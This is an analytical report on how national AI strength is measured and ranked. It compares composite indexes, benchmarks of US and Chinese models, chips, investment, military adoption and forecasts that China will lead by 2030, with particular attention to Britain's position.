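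Stanford also publishes three narrower indexes, and Britain's position varies greatly among them. On policy, governance and public engagement, it came second with 60.21 points, behind the United States with 63.14. On innovation, which covers research, models and computing, the top four were the United States, China, India and Japan. Britain ranked below them, so it scored no more than Japan's 16.96 points. The innovation index is probably the more relevant of the two for a defence ministry interested in technology, and Britain's third place overall does not reflect its weaker position on innovation.

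### How Britain's rank for 2023 changed

The 2023 scores changed before Stanford relaunched the tool in November 2024. An earlier draft of the method paper, *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), used the same number of indicators as the November version and gave Britain 31.89 points, the United Arab Emirates 28.96 and India 28.16. By November, Britain's lead over India had shrunk from 3.73 points to 1.67, and India had overtaken the Emirates. The draft describes the weights as a judgement of relevance alone, whereas the November paper also cites data coverage as a reason for lowering some of them. New weights therefore probably explain much of the change.

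A larger revision came a year later. The new release ranked Britain fifth for 2024 with 16.64 points, behind the United States (78.60), China (36.95), India (21.59) and South Korea (17.24), according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. It also revised the 2023 ranking, putting Britain sixth and India seventh. *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), an Indian news agency story in Daily Excelsior, gives the same scores and ranks.

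| Stanford ranking | Year measured | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 2024 | 2023 | 3rd | 5th |
| November 2024 release | 2023 | 3rd | 4th |
| November 2025 release | 2023 | 6th | 7th |
| November 2025 release | 2024 | 5th | 3rd |

Britain rose from sixth to fifth in Stanford's ranking when compared with its revised rank for 2023, but fell from third to fifth when compared with the rank Stanford first published for that year. The first comparison is fairer because both ranks come from the same release. The original third place remains in speeches and documents written before the revision, which matters because British ministers have claimed that the country is third in the world.

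In its summary of the changes, Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) mentions data up to 2024, "refined indicator coverage" and a "streamlined indicator set", but does not explain Britain's fall. Daily Excelsior lists seven pillars instead of eight, with a new one for talent and none for education or diversity. Outlook Business still describes 42 indicators in eight areas, but this matches the older version of the tool. Daily Excelsior's detailed list of seven fits better with Stanford's "streamlined" set.

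Britain's three-place drop must come from how Stanford measured 2023, since the year was already over, but the exact cause is uncertain. Losing the education pillar could have hurt Britain, which had led in English-language degree courses. Some of that advantage may have survived, because Daily Excelsior reports that the talent pillar includes education programmes. Changes to the weights or the data could matter just as much.

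The revision also makes it unsafe to compare scores across releases. The American lead over China was 29.89 points for 2023 in the first release and 41.65 points for 2024 in the second. Some of the increase may be real, but some may come from the new method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) promised another update by the end of the year, but in early December 2026 the November 2025 release was still the latest.

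### The Tortoise index and its mix of measures

The British news company Tortoise launched its Global AI Index in 2019. According to Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy*, the index aims to measure a country's ability to contribute to the AI boom and profit from it. Its three main categories, implementation, innovation and investment, include subjects that Stanford also covers, such as talent, research and infrastructure.

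Tortoise combines absolute and relative measures, as SecurityInformed explains. An absolute measure, which Tortoise calls scale, is a total, such as the number of AI specialists in a country. A relative measure, which it calls intensity, divides the total by the country's population or the size of its economy. Suppose one country has 50,000 AI specialists among 100 million people, and another has 10,000 among 5 million. The first has five times the scale and the second has four times the intensity, so their order in a combined score depends on how much weight each measure gets.

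Singapore benefits from this mixture of indicators. Britain held third place from 2019 until 2023, when Singapore overtook it. Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* reports that Britain had plenty of talent and research that year but lacked some of the necessary infrastructure. The 2024 scores, in Coughlin's *The world's AI superpowers ranked*, were 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore, 30 for Britain and 28 for France, so third and fifth place were only four points apart.

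The index now carries the name of The Observer, a British newspaper. Its latest edition covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News, and Britain is again fourth behind the United States, China and Singapore. South Korea is fifth. India is 17th, although Stanford ranked it third for 2024. The two rankings' different treatment of population is a likely reason, because India has a great many AI researchers and projects in total but relatively few per person. Taiwan ranks 16th, but Stanford's list of 36 countries omits it despite its importance in making advanced chips.

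Stanford lets users switch between absolute and per-person rankings. In its per-person ranking for 2023, Luxembourg came first with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The ranking that Stanford calls absolute also contains some relative measures, including AI workers as a share of LinkedIn members. These helped Luxembourg, which has fewer than a million people, to come third in the narrower index of economic competitiveness, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09. Relative measures can show how thoroughly a small country uses AI, but a planner needs totals to estimate how much equipment or computing power a rival could bring to a war.

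### A Chinese index

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, produces a composite index with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the index's July 2026 edition scored 46 countries on 41 indicators and gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. China came second in all five main categories, including international cooperation.

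For 2024 the institute put China 19.96 points behind the United States, less than half the gap in Stanford's index for the same year. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that index-makers can report very different gaps between two countries while ranking them in the same order. The institute has placed the United States first in all seven years of its index, although a state institute might be expected to favour its own country.

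The indexes also differ on whether the American lead is growing. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) said the United States was "quickly pulling away" from China. The Chinese institute reports that the gap narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025, and The Observer's index also shows China catching up fast. Part of the difference is due to timing, since Stanford's statement relied on data up to 2023. The choice of indicators also matters. The Chinese institute found that the gap narrowed by more than ten points in patents per person and in influential machine learning models, but widened in venture capital. An index that gave venture capital more weight could show a growing American lead from the same data.

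### The case for an index with adjustable weights

Stanford's team acknowledged many of these problems. Fattorini and colleagues warn that the ranking depends heavily on the weights, and that small adjustments can significantly change the positions of countries below the top few. Only about nine points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth, compared with about 30 between the United States and China. They also warn that an unusual result in one indicator can change a country's rank for a single year. The United Arab Emirates came fifth for 2023 partly because it ranked in the top three for both minority-stake investment and public offerings, whose totals a few large deals can raise. They planned to add three- or five-year averages to make the results steadier.

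They defend the index by saying that people will compare countries anyway. Nestor Maslej, who managed the project, told Stanford HAI that stories about which country leads in AI had become more prominent while clear data remained scarce. The tool was meant to give those stories a factual basis, and it partly succeeds. A politician who says that Britain is third can point to a published score, and a critic can examine its components, as the example of Parliament shows. Outsiders cannot check ASPI's paper counts in the same way because its search terms are secret.

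Stanford had no neutral set of weights to use. Equal weights would make social media posts count as much as supercomputers. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but Fattorini and colleagues point out that the results are harder to interpret. They used expert judgement to set the weights and gave users sliders to change them. Vanessa Parli, Stanford HAI's director of research, said that no other national AI index offered this, although the team's method paper lists Tortoise's index as customisable too.

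A defence ministry could use the sliders to set the weight of social media to zero, raise the weight of computing and see whether its country's rank changed. Reporting the range of ranks under several reasonable sets of weights would be more honest than quoting a single rank. But users can only change the weights of the indicators that Stanford has chosen. The tool cannot compare how well two armies use AI, because it contains no data about armies.

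## Measures of models, chips and military use

Tests of AI models are a better guide to military usefulness than paper counts or composite scores, because they measure what the technology can do. In late 2026 the best American models were still ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by three to seven months, and the United States had far more chips and private money. But armed forces have to adapt a model before they can use it in combat, and adapting it can easily take longer than China needs to catch up.

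### How far behind Chinese models are

Stanford HAI concluded in its 2026 AI Index report that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the index measures the gap in Arena scores. Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

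A percentage difference between such ratings means little. The leading models had ratings of about 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under the standard formula, the higher-rated model can expect to win this share of the votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Many everyday questions are also too easy to reveal a difference between two strong models.

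The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index of ability. It found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI, by contrast, found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first American model to pass that level was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April with a score of 146.8, so China was eight months behind. But the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max was 139.8 to 153.2, and the upper end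 is above the central estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had just released.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. An eight-point gap is a lag of eight months if they gain one point a month, but four months if they gain two. The lag can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

Many recent estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, although Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. It compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same index can make the lag look like either four months or more than eight.

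### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations, which treats models as students and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The probability of success is:

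*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 varied greatly by subject. They were nearly level in competition mathematics, but DeepSeek's model solved 32 per cent of the hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished software test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent respectively.

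The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. Companies can pick tests that suit their models, and published questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, revised its index so that private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of it, and the open-weight gap widened from 3 points to 12.

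CAISI has a stake in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores. A British government body has also reached similar conclusions about hacking, the tested skill closest to military use.

The standing of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 depended heavily on the test used. In July 2026 it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking ability that month, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models. Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according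 to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

Its successor, released in October, did much better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it considered the lag broadly unchanged.

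Three other estimates fall in or near this range:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model, released in June, to an American model from six months earlier. In hacking it matched one from four months earlier.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured how long a task models can complete, judged by the time a person would need, and put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months.
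- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

A defence planner should probably give most weight to the private tests, which point to the longer lags. None of these estimates covers models that companies or governments have not released.

Britain's position in counts and rankings of AI models depends on how Google DeepMind's models are labelled. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and one from Britain, using a hand-picked list that credits Google DeepMind's work to Google. In its late-2025 data, Epoch AI labelled DeepMind's models as both American and British, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score in the world. By 2026 it labelled Gemini 3 Pro as American only.

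### Chips, money and people

Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train models and to run them for many users. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of these chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Estimates by country are less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample in March 2025 and China 15 per cent, but the sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer when it opened that year, has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 class, about one in 3,000 of the world's stock, and British companies have additional chips.

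The United States also has 5,427 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country, though this figure does not account for their size. One manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. A war over the island could stop production, leaving each side to fight with the chips it already had. China is trying to make its own AI chips, but Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) cited reports that only about 40 per cent of Huawei's were usable after manufacture, and forecast that Chinese production would fall short of demand.

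The gap is widest in investment. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion of private money in 2025 and Chinese companies raised $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1. Britain's total was $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the previous year's AI Index. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, warns that the comparison leaves out China's government guidance funds, which invest state money for profit and for national priorities. Recorded Future estimates that these funds put about $16 billion a year into companies that probably work on AI. Adding all of this money to the Chinese total would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1, though some of it may already be counted in the private figure.

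The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. About half of the total decline therefore came in the last year. This threatens future research more than current strength. The direct effect on secret military projects may be smaller, because American security clearances normally require citizenship.

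### From research to a working military system

If a university publishes a better way to recognise vehicles in video, an army that wants to use it in drones first needs access to people who can build the software. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to prevent this problem, but a Chinese company that works for the army may lose foreign customers and suppliers.

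Developers of military AI need military data because ordinary photographs rarely show camouflaged tanks from above, at night or through smoke. Manson (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. A general benchmark would not have revealed Maven's weakness in identifying tanks.

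The finished software has to run on secure computers cut off from the internet, or on the drone itself if the enemy is jamming its radio link. Most of a country's commercial chips are no use for either purpose. The army also has to find money in a budget that officials may have drafted two years earlier, and negotiate a contract that allows updates.

Testers have to try the system in bad weather and against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Soldiers need training to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Engineers must connect it to the radios, maps and weapons that the army already has, and commanders must decide who may act on its results. Strength at one step cannot make up for failure at another, so even an excellent model does not help a gun crew that cannot receive its output. In a composite index, by contrast, a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another.

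These delays can outweigh a lead in research. If an army takes two years to install the world's best model, its technology is two years old on the first day of use. A rival that takes six months to install a model six months behind the frontier has technology that is one year old. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, a programme the Pentagon had started in 2017. The purchase took six months, and NATO called it one of the fastest in its history.

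### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that adoption matters more than invention for national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. Countries gain most when they have enough ordinary engineers and technicians to put the technology to work, even if others make more of the discoveries.

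Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead of France around 1800 because it had more skilled mechanics, although French science was at least as good. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and dominated the market for synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standard parts through its factories. Japan beat American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, despite many Americans' expectations. Ding attributes this partly to American universities, which trained many more people to write software and use computers across the economy.

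A ranking of research papers in 1900 would probably have overestimated Germany by putting it first. Ding thinks observers overestimate China in the same way today, because its ability to spread new technology lags behind its ability to invent it. Military history offers some support for this argument, since Britain built the first aircraft carriers but the American and Japanese navies used them more effectively in the Second World War.

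Three cases is a small sample, however, and each has other explanations. The United States had a huge home market and plentiful resources in 1900, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the 1990s. Ding is also explaining economic growth over several decades, whereas a defence ministry may worry about a war within five years.

Some weapons give a military an advantage without being widely adopted. The United States needed only a few atomic bombs in 1945 to have a capability that no other country possessed. Hacking could be similar, since a small team with the best model might find flaws in an enemy's networks months before anyone else could. A lead of four to seven months could then matter a great deal. It matters much less in logistics, where the benefit depends on thousands of people changing how they work.

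AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Stanford HAI finds that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years and that 88 per cent of organisations use AI. But in almost every business function, fewer than one in ten organisations use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. This fits Ding's view that trying a technology is much quicker than reorganising work around it.

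It is also unclear whether the United States or China is better at adopting AI. The United States ranks 24th in public use of generative AI, at 28.3 per cent, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Recorded Future agrees with Ding that the spread of AI will determine who benefits, but cannot tell which of the two countries is ahead. It finds that China leads in many industries, but bases this on patents, which measure invention at least as much as use.

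Ding's argument is more convincing as a warning against treating a research lead as a military lead than as a reason to expect an American victory, because civilian adoption of a technology does not guarantee that the armed forces will adopt it.

### Counting military AI directly

Analysts could count what armed forces buy and use. Contracts are the easiest records to find, and even the Chinese military publishes some of its tenders. But a contract's headline value is often the maximum a government might spend, and an AI contract may pay mostly for ordinary software.

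Counts of fielded systems are better evidence, especially if they include how many units have the equipment, how often it works and how quickly it receives updates. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, has many users, but most of that use is probably office work. Exercises can show whether a system works with radios, weapons and commanders, although the organisers choose the conditions and publicise the successes.

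Use in war is the hardest test of military AI. American officers told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI had helped them find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no comparable evidence of whether its systems would work. American success against weaker opponents does not prove that the same systems would survive Chinese jamming.

Secrecy hides failures as well as strengths, and it makes exaggeration easier. During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. According to Recorded Future, they got reliable figures only in 1961, from satellite photographs. President Johnson later said, "We were building things we didn't need to build." Satellites can photograph data centres and drones but not the software inside them, so governments may find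 it harder to correct a mistaken belief about military AI.

The table sets out the main measures in order of how directly they bear on military strength, starting with the least direct.

| Measure | Who leads | Date of data | Britain's position | Bearing on military strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's composite score | United States | 2024 | 5th | Very weak: includes no military data |
| Private AI investment | United States, 23 to 1 over China | 2025 | $4.5bn in 2024 | Weak: money for mostly civilian companies |
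| High-impact papers in machine learning | China | 2021–2025 | Far behind both | Weak: a sign of future ability |
| AI researchers | United States, but arrivals are falling | 2025 | Smaller workforce | Weak: few work for armed forces |
| AI chips | United States, about 75% of a partial sample to China's 15% | March 2025 | Very small share | Moderate: an army can use only some of them |
| General-purpose models | United States, by about 3 to 8 months | April–December 2026 | One notable model in 2025 | Moderate: an army must still adapt them |
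| Requested spending on military AI and autonomy | United States, but China publishes no comparable total | 2027 budget request | Over £5bn in four years | Moderate: legislators may refuse, and projects may fail |
| Models' hacking ability | United States, by about 4 to 7 months | July–December 2026 | Tests other countries' models | Fairly strong, but only for cyber operations |
| Fielded AI weapons | Unknown | No comparable count | Unknown | Strong, if the count includes reliability |
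| Use in war | United States has more public evidence than China | 2024–2026 | Little public evidence | Strongest, but details are often secret |

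## Forecasts that China will lead by 2030

Most claims that China will lead the world in AI by 2030 go back to the Chinese government's July 2017 plan, which sets goals but does not predict that China will meet them. Analysts have also made forecasts, mostly about research papers and research spending. Some came true roughly on time and one was six years early, but none measured military strength.

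### The 2017 plan

In the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's cabinet set goals for three dates:

| Date | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150bn yuan | Over 1tn yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400bn yuan | Over 5tn yuan |
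| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels, making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1tn yuan | Over 10tn yuan |

A trillion yuan is about $145 billion at early 2026 exchange rates. The industry targets are precise, but the overall goals are vague enough for officials to declare success on almost any evidence. The 2030 goal does not mention the United States.

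The State Council used rankings to describe China's starting point, noting that the country was second in the world for research papers and patents. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

Most of the plan concerns civilian settings such as factories, farms, hospitals and courts. A short section on military-civil fusion covers defence. The State Council wanted universities, companies, research institutes and arms makers to coordinate regularly, and wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. It also wanted defence technology to flow back into civilian use. The plan lists "national defense construction" among the areas where AI should be widely used by 2025, but gives no target number of systems or other measure of progress.

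### Targets retold as predictions

The Chinese government's 2030 target is evidence of what it wants and where it will probably spend money. Predicting whether China will lead by then requires evidence about money, skills, rivals and past performance. The government may miss its target, or meet it only on paper by defining it generously.

Writers often lose this distinction in later accounts. AI Business' *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019) used a study of citations to Chinese papers as evidence that China would probably reach its 2030 goal early. Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* described an AI superpower that "could effectively destroy the American military by 2030". The article was about a report by Elsa Kania, who helped translate the 2017 plan into English. The plan's goals for 2030 include no such aim.

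In 2021 an American commission warned that China could surpass the United States in AI "if current trends do not change". Axios' headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), kept a condition but changed "could" to "will" and "surpass" to "dominate".

### Two forecasts from trend lines

In February 2018 the US National Science Board, which advises the president and Congress, expected China to pass the United States in total research and development spending by the end of that year if current trends continued. The forecast covered all fields of research, so it is more a test of extrapolating from past growth than of Chinese AI. The magazine Eos reported the figures behind the forecast. In 2015 the United States spent $496.6 billion and China $408.8 billion, adjusted for prices in each country. Chinese spending had grown by about 18 per cent a year since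 2000 and American spending by about 4 per cent. At those rates China would have moved ahead in 2017.

The crossover did not come until 2024. Chinese growth had slowed to 8.7 per cent after inflation by 2023, according to R&D World. Futao Chen, an official at the Chinese embassy in Washington, had told Eos in 2018 that growth would probably slow along with the economy. R&D World also lists a 2014 forecast that put the crossover in 2022, which was closer than the board's later forecast.

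Even the 2024 date depends on how analysts convert yuan into dollars. OECD (2026) figures put Chinese spending at 102 per cent of the American total if 3.5 yuan buy as much research as a dollar, but at 90 to 95 per cent if it takes four yuan. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States. In *It's Official*, Hourihan used the first comparison to announce that China had overtaken the United States, and hoped it might persuade Congress to protect research budgets. Hourihan works for an association of American research universities, which have an interest in protecting those budgets.

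The best-known forecast about AI itself is *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, by Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. They analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018, ranked each year's papers by citations, and calculated the American and Chinese shares of the most-cited papers. They then fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and extended them. In 2018 the United States had 29 per cent of the most-cited tenth of papers and China had 26.5 per cent. On these trends, China would overtake the United States in 2019 for the top half of papers, in early 2020 for the top tenth and in 2025 for the top hundredth.

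Cady and Etzioni counted any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, including Chinese companies such as Alibaba, although they calculated that this affected few papers. Papers from 2018 had had little time to collect citations, so the last point on each line relied on the database's citation estimates. Results were very similar when they used only known citations.

The forecast for the top tenth was about right. ASPI's tracker showed China well ahead in high-impact machine learning papers for 2018–2022, though its searches differ too much from the Allen Institute's to confirm the exact year. The closest evidence for the top hundredth covers a much smaller group, the world's 100 most-cited AI papers. China Services Info, citing Stanford's latest AI Index, reports that the American count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the Chinese count rose from 33 to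 41. The gap shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, China moved ahead in 2025, as Cady and Etzioni predicted.

They had therefore forecast Chinese research well, but did not forecast which country would have the best AI models or the most AI chips. The United States still led in both in 2026.

### How assumptions move the date

To extrapolate a share in a straight line, an analyst divides the remaining gap by the speed at which it has been closing:

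years to crossover = gap in points ÷ points closed per year

The speed depends on the starting year. Here are invented shares of the world's high-impact papers in some field:

| Year | Leader | Challenger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44% | 8% | 36 points |
| 2015 | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| 2020 | 36% | 20% | 16 points |

Between 2010 and 2020, the gap closed by 20 points, or two a year. At that rate, the remaining 16 points would take eight years to close, and the challenger would take the lead in 2028. An analyst who measures from 2015 instead finds that the gap closed by 2.4 points a year, and forecasts 2026.

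Forecasts also depend on how they extend past growth. From 2015 to 2020, China's share of high-impact papers grew by about 10.8 per cent a year, while the United States' share shrank by about 2.1 per cent a year. If those rates continued, China would overtake the United States in 2024. But it would also produce every high-impact paper in the world by 2036, so its share must grow more slowly at some point.

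An S-curve allows for this by rising quickly and then levelling off. Suppose the challenger's share can never exceed 30 per cent. A curve that fits its results for 2015 and 2020 is:

share = 30 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3^(−*t*/5))

where *t* is the number of years after 2020. The forecast now depends on the leader too:

| Data used | Assumption | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | Both shares keep changing by the same percentage | 2024 |
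| 2015–2020 | Straight lines | 2026 |
| 2010–2020 | Straight lines | 2028 |
| 2015–2020 | S-curve for the challenger, straight-line decline for the leader | 2029 |
| 2015–2020 | S-curve for the challenger, leader stays at 36% | Never |

All five forecasts fit the data they use, so a speaker who wants more money for research can pick the earliest. The choice matters less when the gap is small. For the top tenth of papers, Cady and Etzioni had to extrapolate across only 2.5 points, and most reasonable curves would have crossed within a few years. Even a forecast across a small gap can be wrong, however, as the National Science Board's was when it looked less than a year ahead.

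### Official American warnings

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI, published its *Final Report* in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They also warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period unless they adopted AI faster.

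Neither date in the summary is based on a calculation or a measure of leadership. The warning is also very hard to prove wrong, because if the United States still leads in 2031, the commissioners can say that the country listened to them and changed the trend. They wanted the government to act, and in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research a "modest down payment". The warning may still be right, but planners should treat it as the judgement of 15 well-informed people, not as a statistical forecast.

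American intelligence agencies have been more careful, presenting leadership by 2030 as China's goal. Their 2025 threat assessment described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In the 2026 assessment, they gave AI more prominence and called China the most capable competitor. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

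This is a claim about China's intentions, and it could be true even if China fails. Gabbard gave the committee no numerical forecast for AI and no probability that China would succeed, although in the same speech she predicted that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

The agencies' reading of China's aim is a reasonable interpretation, because China can hardly become the world's primary centre of AI innovation while the United States keeps that position. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a summary by a British research institute, went further and called displacing the United States by 2030 an "explicit goal".

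### Public research spending

A newer forecast concerns government spending on R&D. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, calculated that Chinese spending grew by about 90 per cent between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion, while American spending grew by 12 per cent, to $155 billion. Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) explains that the figures are adjusted for differences in prices. Robert Conn, who co-leads the programme, thought the earliest likely date for China to take the lead was 2028, "plus [or] minus one year", according to Down To Earth.

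The date also depends on the type of growth assumed. China moves ahead in 2028, the year that Conn gave as the earliest likely, if each country keeps adding the same number of dollars a year as it did from 2013 to 2023, and in 2026 if each keeps growing at the same percentage rate. American cuts could also bring the date forward. The OECD reports that the US government's R&D budget fell by 7.9 per cent after inflation in 2025.

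The result is still open, and even if Conn is right, it would be weak evidence about AI because the totals cover all of science, from cancer research to astronomy. Private investors pay for most of the work at leading American AI companies, as CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model* points out, so the United States could fall behind in publicly funded science while staying ahead in AI models. Falling behind would probably affect AI later, through the universities that train the companies' researchers.

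### China's record on its 2025 goals

China has met its most easily measured AI goal for 2025, the size of its core AI industry. Its industry minister, Li Lecheng, valued the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target.

| Goal for 2025 | Evidence | Result |
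|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry over 400bn yuan | Over 1.2tn yuan by the minister's count | Met |
| Related industries over 5tn yuan | Official counts use different categories | Uncertain |
| Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | First in the world for downloads of open-source models | Met |
| Major breakthroughs in basic theory | 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, but no agreed test of a breakthrough | Uncertain |
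| Wide use in manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and defence | Over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI; no comparable military figure | Partly met |
| First AI laws and safety assessments | The State Council was calling for improvements to existing systems by 2025 | Probably met |

The industry figures depend on what officials count as AI. The 1.2 trillion yuan figure matches an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that a second institute linked to the same ministry put the "core AI sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, almost four times as much for the same year. If the larger figure is closer to what the State Council meant by "related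 industries" in 2017, China narrowly missed that target.

China passed its 2030 target for the core AI industry five years early but did not take the lead in frontier models. The yuan targets were not a good measure of whether China would lead the world, because they measure the size of its domestic market, which can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than the American market.

### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

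China's newer targets are mostly about getting people and companies to use AI. In August 2025 it launched its AI Plus policy, set out in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. China aims for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It aims to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

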